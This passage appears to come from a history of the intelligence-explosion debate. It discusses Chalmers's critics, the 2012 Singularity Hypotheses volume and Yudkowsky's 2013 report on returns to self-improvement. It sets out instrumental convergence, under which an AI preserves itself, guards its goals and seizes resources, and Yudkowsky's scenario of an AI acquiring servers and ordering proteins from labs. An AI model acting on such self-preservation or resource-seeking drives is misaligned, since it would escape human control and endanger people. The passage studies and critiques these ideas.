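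Some of the difficulty could still be hidden. All these animals inherited neurons from a common ancestor, and nervous systems evolved only once, perhaps by extraordinary luck. No other living species has reached human intelligence, though that may be because humans reached it first and drove their nearest competitors to extinction.

Shulman and Bostrom also estimated how much computing power it would take to repeat evolution on a computer. They put the number of neurons in all the world's animals at about 10²⁵. Simulating that many neurons through a billion years of evolution in one year of computing would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending on the detail of the simulation. The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10¹⁶. Another century of progress at the recent rate would multiply this by nearly 10¹⁵, leaving it just short of the lowest estimate. Engineers could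 avoid much of evolution's waste, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether this would save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom concluded that, under the self-sampling assumption, intelligence might still be extremely hard to evolve, but that evidence from animals rules out many of the ways it could be hard. Chalmers was fairly sympathetic to the self-indication assumption and agreed with them about octopuses. Their paper bears only on whether people can build human-level AI. It neither defends nor tests the institute's best-known claim, that such an AI would then improve itself very quickly.

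### Growth without an explosion

Hanson accepted Chalmers's conclusion but thought it too weak to be interesting, since it followed from historical trends without machines that design better machines. He extended the same series of growth eras as in 2008, this time to an economy that doubles every few months or less. He argued that for many mental tasks, civilisation was already as far beyond our ancestors of 100,000 years ago as they were beyond a mouse. Even IQ scores were rising, by about three points a decade in rich countries.

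Chalmers replied that Hanson had ignored the timing. Three points a decade comes to 90 points in 300 years, which might produce people more intelligent than anyone alive but would not put them as far above us as we are above mice. He also said that Hanson gave no argument for the enormous acceleration his view required. This was unfair, because Hanson's argument was the sequence of growth eras, although a few past transitions are weak evidence for another. Hanson was also looking at what a whole civilisation can do, since that is what cures diseases and ends poverty, while Chalmers was mainly comparing individual systems.

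Hanson also saw conflict between humans and superintelligent machines as a form of the old conflict between generations. Older people already rely on contracts with younger, more capable people for their pensions. He proposed that humans save and pay later generations, including machines, to preserve certain loyalties. He argued that machines that broke such contracts would weaken a legal system they also relied on. Chalmers doubted that humans would have enough to offer, or that vastly more powerful machines would need the human legal system, citing what happened when invading societies met indigenous ones.

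In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter asked whether anyone would notice an intelligence explosion. If a society of minds lived in a virtual world and all its hardware sped up equally, its members would notice only that the outside world seemed to slow drastically. Outsiders might not notice anything, because maximally compressed information looks like random noise. Chalmers thought that outsiders would probably see some effects, if only briefly before they died, and that insiders would still have some processes that had not sped up.

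According to Awret, Hutter argued for a speed explosion and thought the idea of an intelligence explosion first needed a better definition of intelligence. Chalmers agreed that the boundary between the two was hard to draw. He suggested separating faster hardware from better algorithms and stipulating which counts as more intelligence. That leaves forecasts open to dispute afterwards. If machines did a century of research in a year using only ideas that good human scientists would have had, one side could say intelligence had exploded and the other that it had not changed.

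Prinz (2012) argued that if a singularity is likely, it has probably already happened. He relied on Bostrom's simulation argument, which says that if advanced civilisations run many simulations of people like us, simulated people will greatly outnumber unsimulated ones, and we are probably simulated. Prinz inferred that superintelligent beings had created us and would destroy us before we could build machines that threatened them. Chalmers replied that most simulations would probably run unobserved, like a scientist's program left on overnight to collect statistics, and that their owners could keep them from doing harm. Prinz also thought that disease, environmental destruction or weapons might wipe us out before we built such machines. Chalmers did not dispute this, since his conclusion already made an exception for such catastrophes.

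Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, proposed building an "AI Nanny", a mildly superhuman system that would detect and prevent attempts to build anything more intelligent until people understood the risks better. Chalmers objected that a nanny is harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence, so by the time it was ready, someone else would probably have a more intelligent ordinary AI. The objection is strongest if several projects are close together and improving quickly. A project with a long lead might have time to finish the nanny, but Chalmers doubted that the world could coordinate well enough to give one project such a lead.

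### McDermott's objections

McDermott challenged the step from somewhat superhuman AI to superintelligence more directly than anyone else. He first argued that Chalmers's argument was unsound because a series of improvements, "each exponentially smaller than the previous one, will reach a limit". Chalmers replied that McDermott had overlooked the definition of δ, the minimum gain at every step, which keeps the gains from shrinking towards zero.

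Chalmers was right about the logic, but a definition cannot guarantee that real machines will produce such a series. McDermott's point is better understood as a reason to doubt the premise that each machine can create one better by δ. Chalmers accepted that people could question this premise and denied only that McDermott's formal point gave them a reason to do so.

McDermott also argued that no method of building AI can be extended without limit. He doubted that direct programming or artificial evolution would extend far, and considered breakthroughs in hardware too irregular to count on. Chalmers replied that he needed an extendible method only once, to get from human-level AI to something slightly better, and that a small extension would do. After that, the machines would find new methods of their own. This reply removes the need for one method that works indefinitely, but the argument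 then requires a long series of new methods, and more intelligent machines must find them fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of the problem.

McDermott's most technical objection concerned whether P = NP, the best-known open question in computer science. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most specialists believe that no such method exists, and therefore that P ≠ NP. In the title of a separate note, McDermott (2012) claimed that there are no "extendible methods" in Chalmers's sense unless P = NP.

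Muehlhauser and Salamon answered this in their chapter for the Springer volume *Singularity Hypotheses*. In McDermott's formal version, each improved program must be able to quickly solve every problem of a certain size in an NP-complete class, and that size grows with each step. They agreed that P probably does not equal NP, but pointed out that an intelligence explosion requires only that a program improve itself until it vastly outperforms humans, not that it solve every such problem quickly. Planning the shortest route for a delivery van, for example, is a problem of this kind, but a program that usually finds a very good route can be far better than any human planner, even if it sometimes misses the best one.

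Muehlhauser later said that he had sent the passage to McDermott, who agreed with it. The passage did not address McDermott's other doubt, whether existing methods can be extended far enough, but Muehlhauser considered Chalmers's reply to that doubt adequate. Because of a misunderstanding with the editors, the journal printed a faulty draft of McDermott's paper, so readers had to be careful which version they used.

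P versus NP is still open in 2026, but a related assumption has been refuted. The New York Times (2026), in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*, reported that OpenAI's AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in work released that October. The hypothesis was that the worst-case time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is an NP-complete problem in which one has to find values of true and false that satisfy a long list of short conditions. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026) wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that the result came with a machine-checked proof and that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic (2026) published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. An algorithm can run faster than exponential time and still be too slow to put 3-SAT in P. Suppose, for illustration,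 that it takes 2 to the power √*n* steps for *n* variables. With 10,000 variables, that is about 10³⁰ steps, while an algorithm that takes *n*³ steps needs 10¹².

The refutation therefore does not disprove McDermott's assumption that P ≠ NP. Even a proof that P ≠ NP would rule out only methods that meet his very demanding definition, and a proof that P = NP would remove his objection without showing that machines' gains stay large from one generation to the next. The refutation does show that AI can find an algorithm that a widely used assumption had ruled out, but one such discovery cannot show how much harder the next will be.

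Chalmers had another answer to McDermott, which did not depend on better algorithms. He imagined a being that achieved in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years, and thought it would be at least as far above us as we are above dogs. The example is poorly chosen, because much of those five years went into building reactors and factories, which fast thinking could not do in a second. An example from mathematics or programming would work better.

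### The proportionality thesis and the superteacher

The two most relevant objections, from McDermott and Aleksander, both bear on Chalmers's assumption that a more intelligent machine is a proportionately better designer. Chalmers called it "a mild disappointment" that none of the commentators had focused on this proportionality thesis. But at least one of them, Aleksander, had questioned it. According to Awret's summary, he argued that increases in intelligence may bring diminishing returns in design ability. Chalmers's reply to him discussed only how far off human-level AI is and the need for self-knowledge.

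The supporters did not examine the thesis in any depth either. Frank Tipler, a physicist, argued that the laws of physics require intelligent machines to steer the final collapse of the universe. Chalmers noted that even if this were true, the machines might not need to be more intelligent than people. Schmidhuber relied on his own Gödel machines, programs that rewrite themselves whenever they can prove that the change is an improvement, but working versions lagged far behind the theory. The symposium covered many objections to the claim that people can build human-level AI, but included little discussion of whether AI would keep improving after that.

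Chalmers thought one of the most interesting responses came from outside the symposium. At a discussion in Berkeley, a teacher in the audience suggested that Good's reasoning might apply to teaching. In Chalmers's version of the argument, a superteacher is a teacher, trained by us, who surpasses every existing teacher at every teaching activity. Training teachers is one of those activities, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and the resulting "teaching explosion" would far surpass what education achieves today.

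Few people would expect this to happen, although every step matches one of Good's. Chalmers found two likely faults. People may not know how to train a superteacher, and a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who themselves teach 10 per cent better, especially as they approach the limits of what a brain can learn. He added that a defender of Good could argue that AI design is different. One difference is that a teacher has to work with the brains pupils already have, whereas a designer can give the next machine more memory or a new architecture. That removes one source of diminishing returns, but good designs could still become harder to find.

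## The 2012 Springer volume Singularity Hypotheses

In 2012, the year of the journal symposium, Springer published *Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection of nineteen essays on the same subject by computer scientists, philosophers, economists, futurists and others. The editors were the computer scientist Amnon Eden and the philosophers James Moor, Johnny Søraker and Eric Steinhart. They thought that scientists could not take up the idea of a singularity until someone had restated it as a "coherent and falsifiable conjecture". They therefore asked the contributors fifteen questions, including what evidence could refute the idea and what conditions an intelligence explosion would need.

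Seventeen of the essays come with short comments by other people, often critics. Hanson commented on two and Vinge on three, and Kurzweil answered an attack on his own work. The authors did not reply in the book, whereas Chalmers had closed the journal symposium with a reply to his commentators.

The institute's staff wrote three of the essays. Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that an intelligence explosion was likely, Muehlhauser and Louie Helm discussed how hard it is to specify human values, and Yudkowsky wrote about Friendly AI. The last part of the book contains essays by sceptics, and Yudkowsky and his colleague Michael Anissimov each wrote a comment on one of these essays.

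### The institute's case, restated

In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, Muehlhauser and Salamon defended three claims:

1. There is a substantial chance that people will create human-level AI before 2100.
2. If they do, there is a good chance that vastly superhuman AI will follow through an intelligence explosion.
3. An uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously.

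They left out several assumptions that had put academics off. Their argument did not require computing power to keep growing exponentially, or machines to be conscious. They also avoided telling a detailed story about the future, because a story with many steps is unlikely to come true even if each step is probable. They argued that an intelligence explosion, like the evolution of eyes, could come about in several different ways. They addressed McDermott's objection about P and NP in a footnote.

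Muehlhauser posted drafts on LessWrong and took many of the readers' suggestions. One passage compares AI research to digging a ditch, which goes faster if more diggers arrive with better equipment. In the draft the new diggers had amphetamines, and a reader suggested backhoes instead. Another reader found the passage on decisions under uncertainty unclear and offered a replacement, which the authors printed almost word for word. The authors kept the vague claim that AI had a "significant probability" of arriving this century, although a newcomer to the subject said the evidence did not clearly lead to that conclusion and someone else asked for a proper probability distribution.

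### Fifty-six years without AI

Muehlhauser and Salamon had reasons to be vague. Experts had a poor record of predicting AI, and nobody had a reliable method for forecasting technology decades ahead, though they still considered several methods.

Suppose that AI has the same chance of arriving every year, and that nobody knows what that chance is. By 2012, 56 years had passed without AI since the Dartmouth conference of 1956, where AI research began as a field. If the yearly chance were 90 per cent, the probability of 56 years without AI would be 10⁻⁵⁶. At 10 per cent it would be 0.3 per cent, and at 1 per cent it would be 57 per cent. The 56 years are therefore strong evidence against a high yearly chance, but almost no evidence about whether to expect AI in 200 years or in 2 million.

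A forecast also requires an assumption about how likely each weighting was before the first toss. Laplace's rule of succession, which the paper cites, treats all weightings as equally likely. After 56 failures, it makes the probability of AI within the next *n* years *n*/(*n* + 57), which is about 20 per cent by 2026 and 61 per cent by 2100. If the count begins instead with the first conference on artificial general intelligence in 2008, the figure for 2100 rises to 95 per cent. The paper acknowledges that the starting point matters, and offers the model only as a first estimate to adjust in the light of other evidence. The model also assumes that the chance of success is the same every year, however many researchers are at work, which is the mistake the paper's ditch example illustrates.

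They concluded that it was misguided to be 90 per cent confident either that AI would arrive within the century or that it would not. They admitted that this claim about timing "is not scientific", but considered it reasonable. This modest claim was enough for their purpose, since even a 10 per cent chance of its arriving would justify preparing.

### What machines could do better

Muehlhauser and Salamon defined intelligence as optimisation power divided by resources used. Optimisation power is an agent's ability to achieve its goals in many different environments. If two agents are equally successful, the one that needs far less computing time is more intelligent. They illustrated the idea within a single domain, chess, where the program Deep Junior matched the world champion's level in 2003 with a hundredth of the computing speed that Deep Blue had needed in 1997.

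Next they listed seven advantages that an AI might have over people:

- It could run on far more hardware than fits in a skull.
- Its signals could travel much faster than the 75 metres per second of nerve fibres.
- It could carry out long chains of steps, whereas slow neurons limit the brain to about 100 in any rapid computation.
- Its owners could copy it, with all its skills, onto any suitable computer.
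- Researchers could edit it precisely and test the results.
- Copies with the same goals could work together without the usual conflicts of interest.
- It could reason and follow plans more consistently than people do.

The first item fits badly with the definition. As a LessWrong reader pointed out, more hardware adds optimisation power but also uses more resources, so it need not add intelligence. The authors concede this in a footnote to the printed chapter. The definition also needs a numerical scale for optimisation power, which they did not supply, so it does not solve Chalmers's problem of how to measure intelligence.

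Copying is probably the most important advantage, because training one expert would yield as many copies as the hardware could run. The same reader doubted that copying would help research as much as it seems to, since a billion Einsteins might all ignore quantum physics. Shared blind spots are a real weakness, though owners could edit the copies to introduce variety.

### Why a machine would improve itself

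Chalmers had thought that an intelligence explosion was most likely to fail because machines or people might not want it. Muehlhauser and Salamon answered with an idea from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and from Bostrom, now known as instrumental convergence. It holds that agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same intermediate ones, because these are useful for almost any purpose. The chapter gives four:

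1. Staying in existence, because an agent that no longer exists cannot pursue its goals.
2. Keeping its final goals unchanged, because an agent with new goals would stop working towards the present ones.
3. Becoming more rational and intelligent, because better decisions achieve more.
4. Acquiring resources.

The third gives the AI a motive for recursive self-improvement, and the fourth explains why the result could be deadly even if the AI had nothing against people. The paper quoted Yudkowsky's remark that "you are made of atoms it can use for something else". It concluded that human extinction was the default outcome and recommended that AI safety research advance faster than research on AI's abilities.

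The argument applies only to systems that pursue final goals of their own, and Karnofsky had denied that AI needed to do so. The second and third goals are also in tension. An AI that rewrites itself or builds a successor risks changing its goals by accident, and the paper listed keeping goals stable during self-improvement as an unsolved problem. Until an AI had solved it, the wish to preserve its goals would be a reason to limit its self-improvement.

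### The last few per cent

A motive does not guarantee rapid progress. In another footnote, Muehlhauser and Salamon used a point of Hanson's to explain why progress might speed up suddenly. A hypothetical AI design project consists of 100 equal tasks, done one after another, each of which takes a person one day. The table shows what happens as an AI takes over more of them.

| Tasks the AI does | Days of human work left | Speed-up if the AI's work takes no time | Speed-up if the AI is ten times as fast as people |
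|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 2 | 1.82 |
| 51 | 49 | 2.04 | 1.85 |
| 98 | 2 | 50 | 8.5 |
| 99 | 1 | 100 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 0 | No limit from people | 10 |

If the AI's own work takes almost no time, automating the 51st task barely speeds up the project, while automating the 99th halves the remaining human work and doubles the project's speed. Automating the last task removes the human bottleneck. A long period of modest gains could therefore be followed by a sudden acceleration. This depends heavily on the AI being extremely fast. As the final column shows, if it works only ten times as fast as people, automating the 99th task adds less than a tenth to the project's speed. The last tasks may also be the hardest to automate, so moving from 98 to 99 could take much longer than moving from 50 to 51.

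The authors did not say how fast or how local a takeoff would be. They noted the "significant debate" on both points and cited the exchange between Hanson and Yudkowsky. Taking no position made the chapter easier to defend, but left its second claim without much support. The seven advantages are good reasons to expect machines to surpass people eventually, but whether they do so through an intelligence explosion depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find, which the chapter does not examine.

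### Hanson's comment

In his printed comment, Hanson objected that the authors' worries had little to do with AI, though he did not dispute their forecast. He quoted their warning that people could not negotiate with superior machines, replacing the words for machines with "descendants". As in the journal symposium, he saw an old conflict between generations. He argued that faster change worsens this conflict by widening the differences in power and values between generations whose lives overlap.

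Hanson was troubled by Muehlhauser and Salamon's remedy, which was to give the first superhuman AI carefully chosen goals. They thought that such an AI could permanently prevent anyone from building an unsafe one. Hanson compared this with political totalitarianism and called it "value totalitarianism". Either every team in the world would have to agree on the right values, or the first to succeed would have to stop all the others. He doubted that this was possible and feared the concentration of power needed to attempt it, though he accepted that it belonged among the options.

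The chapter had already answered the first part of Hanson's objection in its reply to his symposium paper. It argued that earlier conflicts between generations had wiped out some peoples, but a conflict with AI might end the whole species. Human children also inherit much of their parents' nature, and an AI might not. Hanson's point about power is harder to answer, because the danger he described would remain even if the technical work on goals succeeded.

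### Seven bottlenecks

Loosemore and Goertzel, both AI researchers, took up the question of speed that the institute's authors had avoided. They assumed that someone had built an AI able to understand its own design and work in an AI laboratory, and asked whether anything would prevent research from becoming 100 or 1,000 times as fast. They worked through seven possible bottlenecks that FHI's Anders Sandberg had posted to a mailing list in 2011.

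Two of the objections were economic, and they dismissed both because governments and companies would invest heavily in such a machine. If its software proved too complex to improve, it could run on faster hardware. If it needed a supercomputer, copies would be scarce and the explosion would begin slowly, but the machines would help lower hardware costs. The limits set by bandwidth and the speed of light seemed distant, because signals in the brain are so slow that electronics could make them a thousand times faster before reaching those limits.

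The remaining bottleneck was the time experiments take. Loosemore and Goertzel argued that laboratories complain about the cost of good scientists, not about how slowly physical processes run. They thought it would be a strange coincidence if science had run short of talent and reached the physical limit on the speed of experiments at the same time. They concluded that more intelligence would lead to quicker experiments.

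This shows that improvement is possible, but not that a thousandfold speed-up is. The arithmetic of the 100 tasks applies here too. If a project that now takes 100 days includes one day of waiting that no amount of intelligence can shorten, it can't run more than 100 times as fast. For a thousandfold speed-up, such waiting would have to take up less than a thousandth of the project's current duration. Falling back on faster hardware has the same weakness, because designing new chips requires building and testing them.

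In his comment on the chapter, the futurist Peter Bishop questioned its premise. He wrote that people do not understand their own design, and that if the first such AI were a neural network, it might not understand its own either. Developers did go on to build neural networks of the kind he described. This lack of understanding has mattered less than Loosemore and Goertzel would have expected, since neural networks that nobody fully understands now help with AI research.

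### The sceptics

The physicist Theodore Modis attacked the idea of endless acceleration. He argued that natural growth follows an S-curve, in which the rate of growth is proportional both to the growth already achieved and to the growth still to come. The formula is *X*(*t*) = *M*/(1 + e^(−*a*(*t* − *t*₀))), where *M* is the ceiling, *t*₀ the midpoint and *a* the steepness. Early on, the curve looks like an exponential, but by the time it reaches 13 per cent of its ceiling, the matching exponential is 15 per cent above it. Modis concluded from American oil production, computer chips and world population that when a trend starts to look explosive, it has usually covered at least 7 per cent of the distance to its ceiling, which leaves at most a fourteenfold increase.

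He added that societies keep dangerous trends in check without planning to. Road deaths in the United States stayed near 24 per 100,000 people a year for about six decades from the 1920s, despite enormous changes in the number and speed of cars. Such adjustment takes years, so it would help little in a takeoff lasting weeks.

Modis was criticizing Kurzweil, and his argument is much weaker against the institute's position. Muehlhauser and Salamon did not assume that any trend would stay exponential, and they cited his chapter when they said so. An intelligence explosion that ended at some physical limit would also be an S-curve. The important question is how high that limit is, and past growth in oil or population provides no evidence about that.

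Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti went further and argued that the pace of change was already slowing. According to Eden and colleagues' summary, Selmer Bringsjord and two co-authors compared belief in the singularity with fideism, the religious view that faith does not need evidence or reason. This criticism fits some enthusiasts better than it fits Muehlhauser and Salamon, who set out their evidence and said how weak some of it was.

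The most authoritative sceptics were a panel of leading AI researchers that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) set up in 2008. Its chairs, Horvitz and Selman, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control. The panel wanted to reassure the public that such outcomes were unlikely and to explain why experts were comfortable, but its interim report contains no such explanation. The report mentions that AI researchers themselves found progress somewhat disappointing, which may explain their scepticism but is not an argument about what would happen after a breakthrough. Karnofsky later looked for the experts' hidden counterarguments and found none, which suggests that the panel may not have had a detailed case. The panel did recommend more research on what "intelligence explosion" means and on how to verify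 the behaviour of complex systems.

### The forecasts in 2026

The editors had asked for claims that evidence could refute, and Modis supplied the most. He has done badly on several of them.

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Internet use would level off at 72% of people in the United States, a little over 67% in the European Union and 33% elsewhere | Over 90% in the United States and the European Union, and about two-thirds elsewhere |
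| The number of transistors on a processor would rise at most about eightfold | About 29-fold on Nvidia's largest processors from 2012 to 2024, though the later model joins two chips |
| Growth in American output would slow progressively from 2013 | Growth of 2 to 3% in most years, with no steady decline |
| Versions of Windows would have ever shorter lives after Windows XP | Windows 10 went more than six years without a successor, longer than XP |

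These errors reveal a weakness in the method. Many different S-curves fit the early part of a trend almost equally well, so the ceiling is hard to estimate until growth has visibly slowed. Modis's criticism of simple exponentials has held up better. He calculated that if historical milestones had kept accelerating at their past rate, 2025 alone would have brought more of them than the whole twentieth century, which did not happen. Plebe and Perconti's slowdown is harder to judge, because productivity has grown slowly in many rich countries since 2012 but progress in AI has sped up.

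Bringsjord and his co-authors fared worst in a comment on an essay by Schmidhuber. They called automatic programming, in which a computer writes a program from a description of what it should do, "wholly and embarrassingly stalled". They added that recognising handwriting with neural networks had nothing to do with human language, and promised to take notice when a machine could debate them sensibly in real time. Neural networks now do this and write much of the world's new software. No system yet meets their strictest standard for automatic programming, which is to produce a provably correct program for any computable function.

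Loosemore and Goertzel correctly expected that a wave of investment in general AI would rival the internet boom of the 1990s and that large teams would matter more than lone inventors. But their argument also relied on much faster hardware, which human engineers have not developed. Processor clock speeds have less than doubled since 2012, and most of the gains in performance have come from doing more calculations in parallel.

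Muehlhauser and Salamon's main claims cover the period to 2100, but they also named two theoretical advances that made them more hopeful about AI, Schmidhuber's Gödel machine and Hutter's AIXI. AIXI is a mathematical description of an ideal learner that weighs every computable explanation of what it observes, giving simpler ones more weight. No computer can run AIXI, but a rough approximation had learned Pac-Man, and Hutter thought it would be sensational if one algorithm could learn hundreds of such games by trial and error. DeepMind published a program that learned dozens of them in 2015, but it used a deep neural network, and today's leading systems did not develop from either theory. Muehlhauser and Salamon also listed very large datasets among the things that might speed up progress, and that suggestion proved more successful.

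The AAAI panel's doubts about an intelligence explosion remain untested, since no takeoff of the kind it discussed has happened. The panel also gave shorter-term warnings, which have come true. It predicted that criminals and hostile governments would use AI, that machines expressing feelings they may not have would cause psychological problems, and that courts would have to decide who is liable for what autonomous systems do.

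## Yudkowsky's 2013 report on returns to self-improvement

In a long technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) examined Chalmers's proportionality thesis, the assumption that more intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. Neither the journal symposium nor the Springer volume looked closely at this assumption. Yudkowsky asked about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more cognitive ability a system gains when it uses its ability to improve itself. It might do this by acquiring more computers, running faster or finding better algorithms.

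Yudkowsky set aside whether an AI would want to improve itself as fast as it could, and whether governments would stop it. He had seen people argue in circles, saying first that an intelligence explosion didn't matter because a monitoring regime would prevent it, and then that the regime didn't matter because an explosion was impossible. He added that if the fastest possible improvement turned out to be slow, nobody would need to design an AI that held back.

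### The multiplication factor

As in 2008, Yudkowsky used Fermi's 1942 reactor in Chicago as his example, though he said he was not arguing by analogy. In the reactor, *k* is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces by causing fissions. For an AI, it is roughly how much further improvement each improvement makes possible.

Suppose a first improvement is worth one unit. If *k* is 0.9, it leads to another 0.9 units, then 0.81, then 0.729, and the series adds up to 10. If *k* is 1.1, the total grows without limit. The fiftieth round of reinvestment yields about 117 units, and the total by then is about 1,280. At 2.3, Yudkowsky's rough figure for a nuclear explosion, the fiftieth round yields about a billion billion units.

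He described three possible futures. One, an "intelligence fizzle", occurs if *k* is below 1. For example, if an AI's gain is only the base-10 logarithm of the work it invests, a million units of work bring a gain of 6. If the AI then invests those 6 units along with the original million, the gain is 6.0000026. In such a world, engineers might build a machine as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, but millions of copies would achieve little more than one, and it would be cheaper to hire people. Yudkowsky knew of nobody who had defended this view at length, though he allowed that people who expect nothing interesting to happen have little reason to write papers about it.

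If *k* is slightly above 1, the result is an "intelligence combustion". The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades, and a single AI would add little to the work of seven billion people. Growth would speed up as machines took over more of the work, but people would have some time to react. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had not confirmed that the description was fair.

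The third future, the intelligence explosion, requires *k* to be well above 1 and each round to be short. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI rewrites its software or acquires far more servers until it can predict how proteins fold. It then emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, and uses the proteins to build molecular machinery and faster processors.

The length of a round matters as much as *k*. In the Chicago pile, *k* was 1.0006, but about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out late, from the breakdown of fission products. Without these delayed neutrons, *k* would have been only 0.9946, so their delay limited how fast the reaction could grow, and the radiation took two minutes to double. If the prompt neutrons, which fission releases almost immediately, had given a *k* of 1.0006 on their own, the radiation would have doubled every tenth of a second.

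Yudkowsky therefore expected an AI to choose quick improvements over large ones. An investment that grows by 0.1 per cent every hour, with the gains reinvested, grows more than 6,000-fold in a year, far more than one that returns a hundredfold after a year. An AI can change code or rent servers quickly, but a chip factory takes years to build, and waiting for one would hold the AI back much as the pile was held back.

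### What brains and evolution suggest

Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzees' brains. Yudkowsky warned against treating this as a measure of what extra hardware achieves, because most of the difference between the species is probably in how the brain works. He argued instead from the human brain's energy use, which is about a fifth of the body's total. When a mutation makes a brain more efficient, natural selection can shrink the brain and free energy for something else, such as the immune system. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, so he concluded that better wiring must have made additional brain tissue more worthwhile. Economists call the equivalent effect the Jevons paradox. For example, more efficient light bulbs can lead people to spend more on lighting.

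This is good evidence that returns did not diminish sharply in that period, but it doesn't show how large they were. There is also some evidence that further brain growth later stopped bringing a net benefit. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, and Yudkowsky accepted that there had been no strong selection for larger brains in recent evolutionary history.

He also returned to his 2008 argument that evolution did not need exponentially more time for each step towards human intelligence. A critic could reply that selection on brains may have grown stronger, so that later steps took much more selection in the same amount of time. Yudkowsky agreed that this had probably happened, but used population genetics to limit how much it could explain. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading through a population of *N* individuals,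 and takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to do so. With a 3 per cent advantage and 500,000 individuals, the chance is 6 per cent and the time 875 generations. If the advantage were a thousand times smaller, the chance would be 0.006 per cent and the time 875,000 generations, which is longer than the period since our ancestors split from chimpanzees. If each mutation had brought a much smaller advantage than the one before, human intelligence would have stopped evolving.

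However, the formula is about reproductive success, not intelligence. Yudkowsky conceded that a small mental advantage might bring a large reproductive advantage, for instance if everyone tried to mate with whoever seemed cleverest. An AI improving its own code would not benefit from this effect.

Opponents could also say that humans gained their advantage by acquiring language, which lets them accumulate knowledge across generations, and that a species can make this gain only once. Yudkowsky thought humans might be only slightly past this threshold, since they can't copy a skill from one brain to another as machines could. He doubted that such a young species had already crossed every important threshold, but admitted that records of past growth could hardly settle the question.

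He was more confident that AI would pass quickly through the last stretch before the human level. Chimpanzees and humans share most of their brain structures, so he would have been astonished if engineers took eighty years to match *Homo erectus* and another ninety to match modern humans. However, language models could write passable essays before robots could handle objects as well as a chimpanzee, so the evolutionary sequence has been a poor guide to which abilities are hard for engineers.

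### Chess programs, chips and scientists

Evidence from computer chess can support either side. Each doubling of a program's computing power adds a roughly constant number of points to its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, so exponential growth in computing power brings only linear gains. Yudkowsky pointed out that better software had brought much larger gains. Deep Blue was rated about 2,700 and ran at 11.8 billion operations per second, while the later program Deep Rybka 3 was rated 3,202 at 2.4 billion. A player rated 500 points above an opponent can expect to score about 95 per cent of the available game points. The comparison is rough, because Rybka earned its rating against other computers.

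The pessimistic reading also depends on the choice of scale, as Chalmers's argument did. Every 400 rating points multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in the odds of winning. Whether chess shows diminishing returns depends on whether the rating or the odds better resemble the ability an AI would use to improve itself.

Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, looks more favourable to an explosion. Intel had to invest exponentially more money and research time in each generation of chips, but the chips improved exponentially at a faster rate. Science as a whole looks much less favourable. The number of papers was doubling about every 27 years, yet Yudkowsky doubted that the world had changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. A sceptic would conclude that discoveries get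 harder to make, and that a self-improving AI would face the same problem. Yudkowsky mostly blamed the way people organise research, and thought that a single AI spreading onto more hardware would avoid this, but he said that the sociology of science was not his field. This was the weakest part of his case, because he explained away the evidence closest to the question without data on why scientists' productivity had fallen.

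To show how badly people combine their efforts, Yudkowsky cited a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov played against more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves over the internet. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. Yudkowsky later added in a footnote that Kasparov had apparently been reading his opponents' online discussions, which weakens the example.

Yudkowsky thought that added mental power would help least if it came from more minds, more if it came from larger or faster minds, and most if it came from better-designed minds. The growth model that Hanson had cited in 2008 allowed only for more minds. After reading a draft, Hanson replied that leaving a factor out of a model did not mean he considered it negligible. Yudkowsky accepted this but thought the omission made Hanson's forecasts predictably too low.

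An AI that thinks quickly may still have to wait for slow equipment. Particle physicists already schedule every minute on their accelerators, so thinking faster would not obviously help them, whereas mathematicians are limited almost entirely by thought. Yudkowsky argued that most research is closer to mathematics, since most laboratories close at night so that people can sleep. He added that an AI would invest in better equipment if equipment became the bottleneck, but conceded that building it could slow an intelligence explosion.

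Having conceded this delay, Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence might get past it by working out how proteins fold, which he expected to lead very soon to molecular nanotechnology. DeepMind's AlphaFold, a specialised program that could not improve itself, largely solved the prediction of single protein structures in 2020, but no molecular nanotechnology of the kind he described has followed. Predicting structures was therefore a much smaller step towards building such technology than he had assumed, which strengthens the argument that physical work would slow a takeoff.

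### The outside view and the Lucas critique

Some of this evidence points to growing returns and some to shrinking ones. Yudkowsky thought it a mistake to pick one historical curve and expect AI to follow it. He wanted a causal model that would explain all the curves together, which brought him back to his disagreement with Hanson over method.

Hanson recommended the outside view, a term from psychology for making predictions from similar past cases. People who picture the details of a project tend to be too optimistic about when they will finish it. They predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately if they recall when they finished last year. For AI, Hanson looked at earlier jumps in economic growth.

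Yudkowsky answered with an argument that the economist Robert Lucas published in 1976. Economists had observed that unemployment was lower when inflation was higher. When the American central bank tried to use this relationship to reduce unemployment, workers and firms came to expect inflation, and the relationship shifted. Lucas concluded that forecasters should model the causes of people's behaviour, because an observed pattern may not hold after a policy changes.

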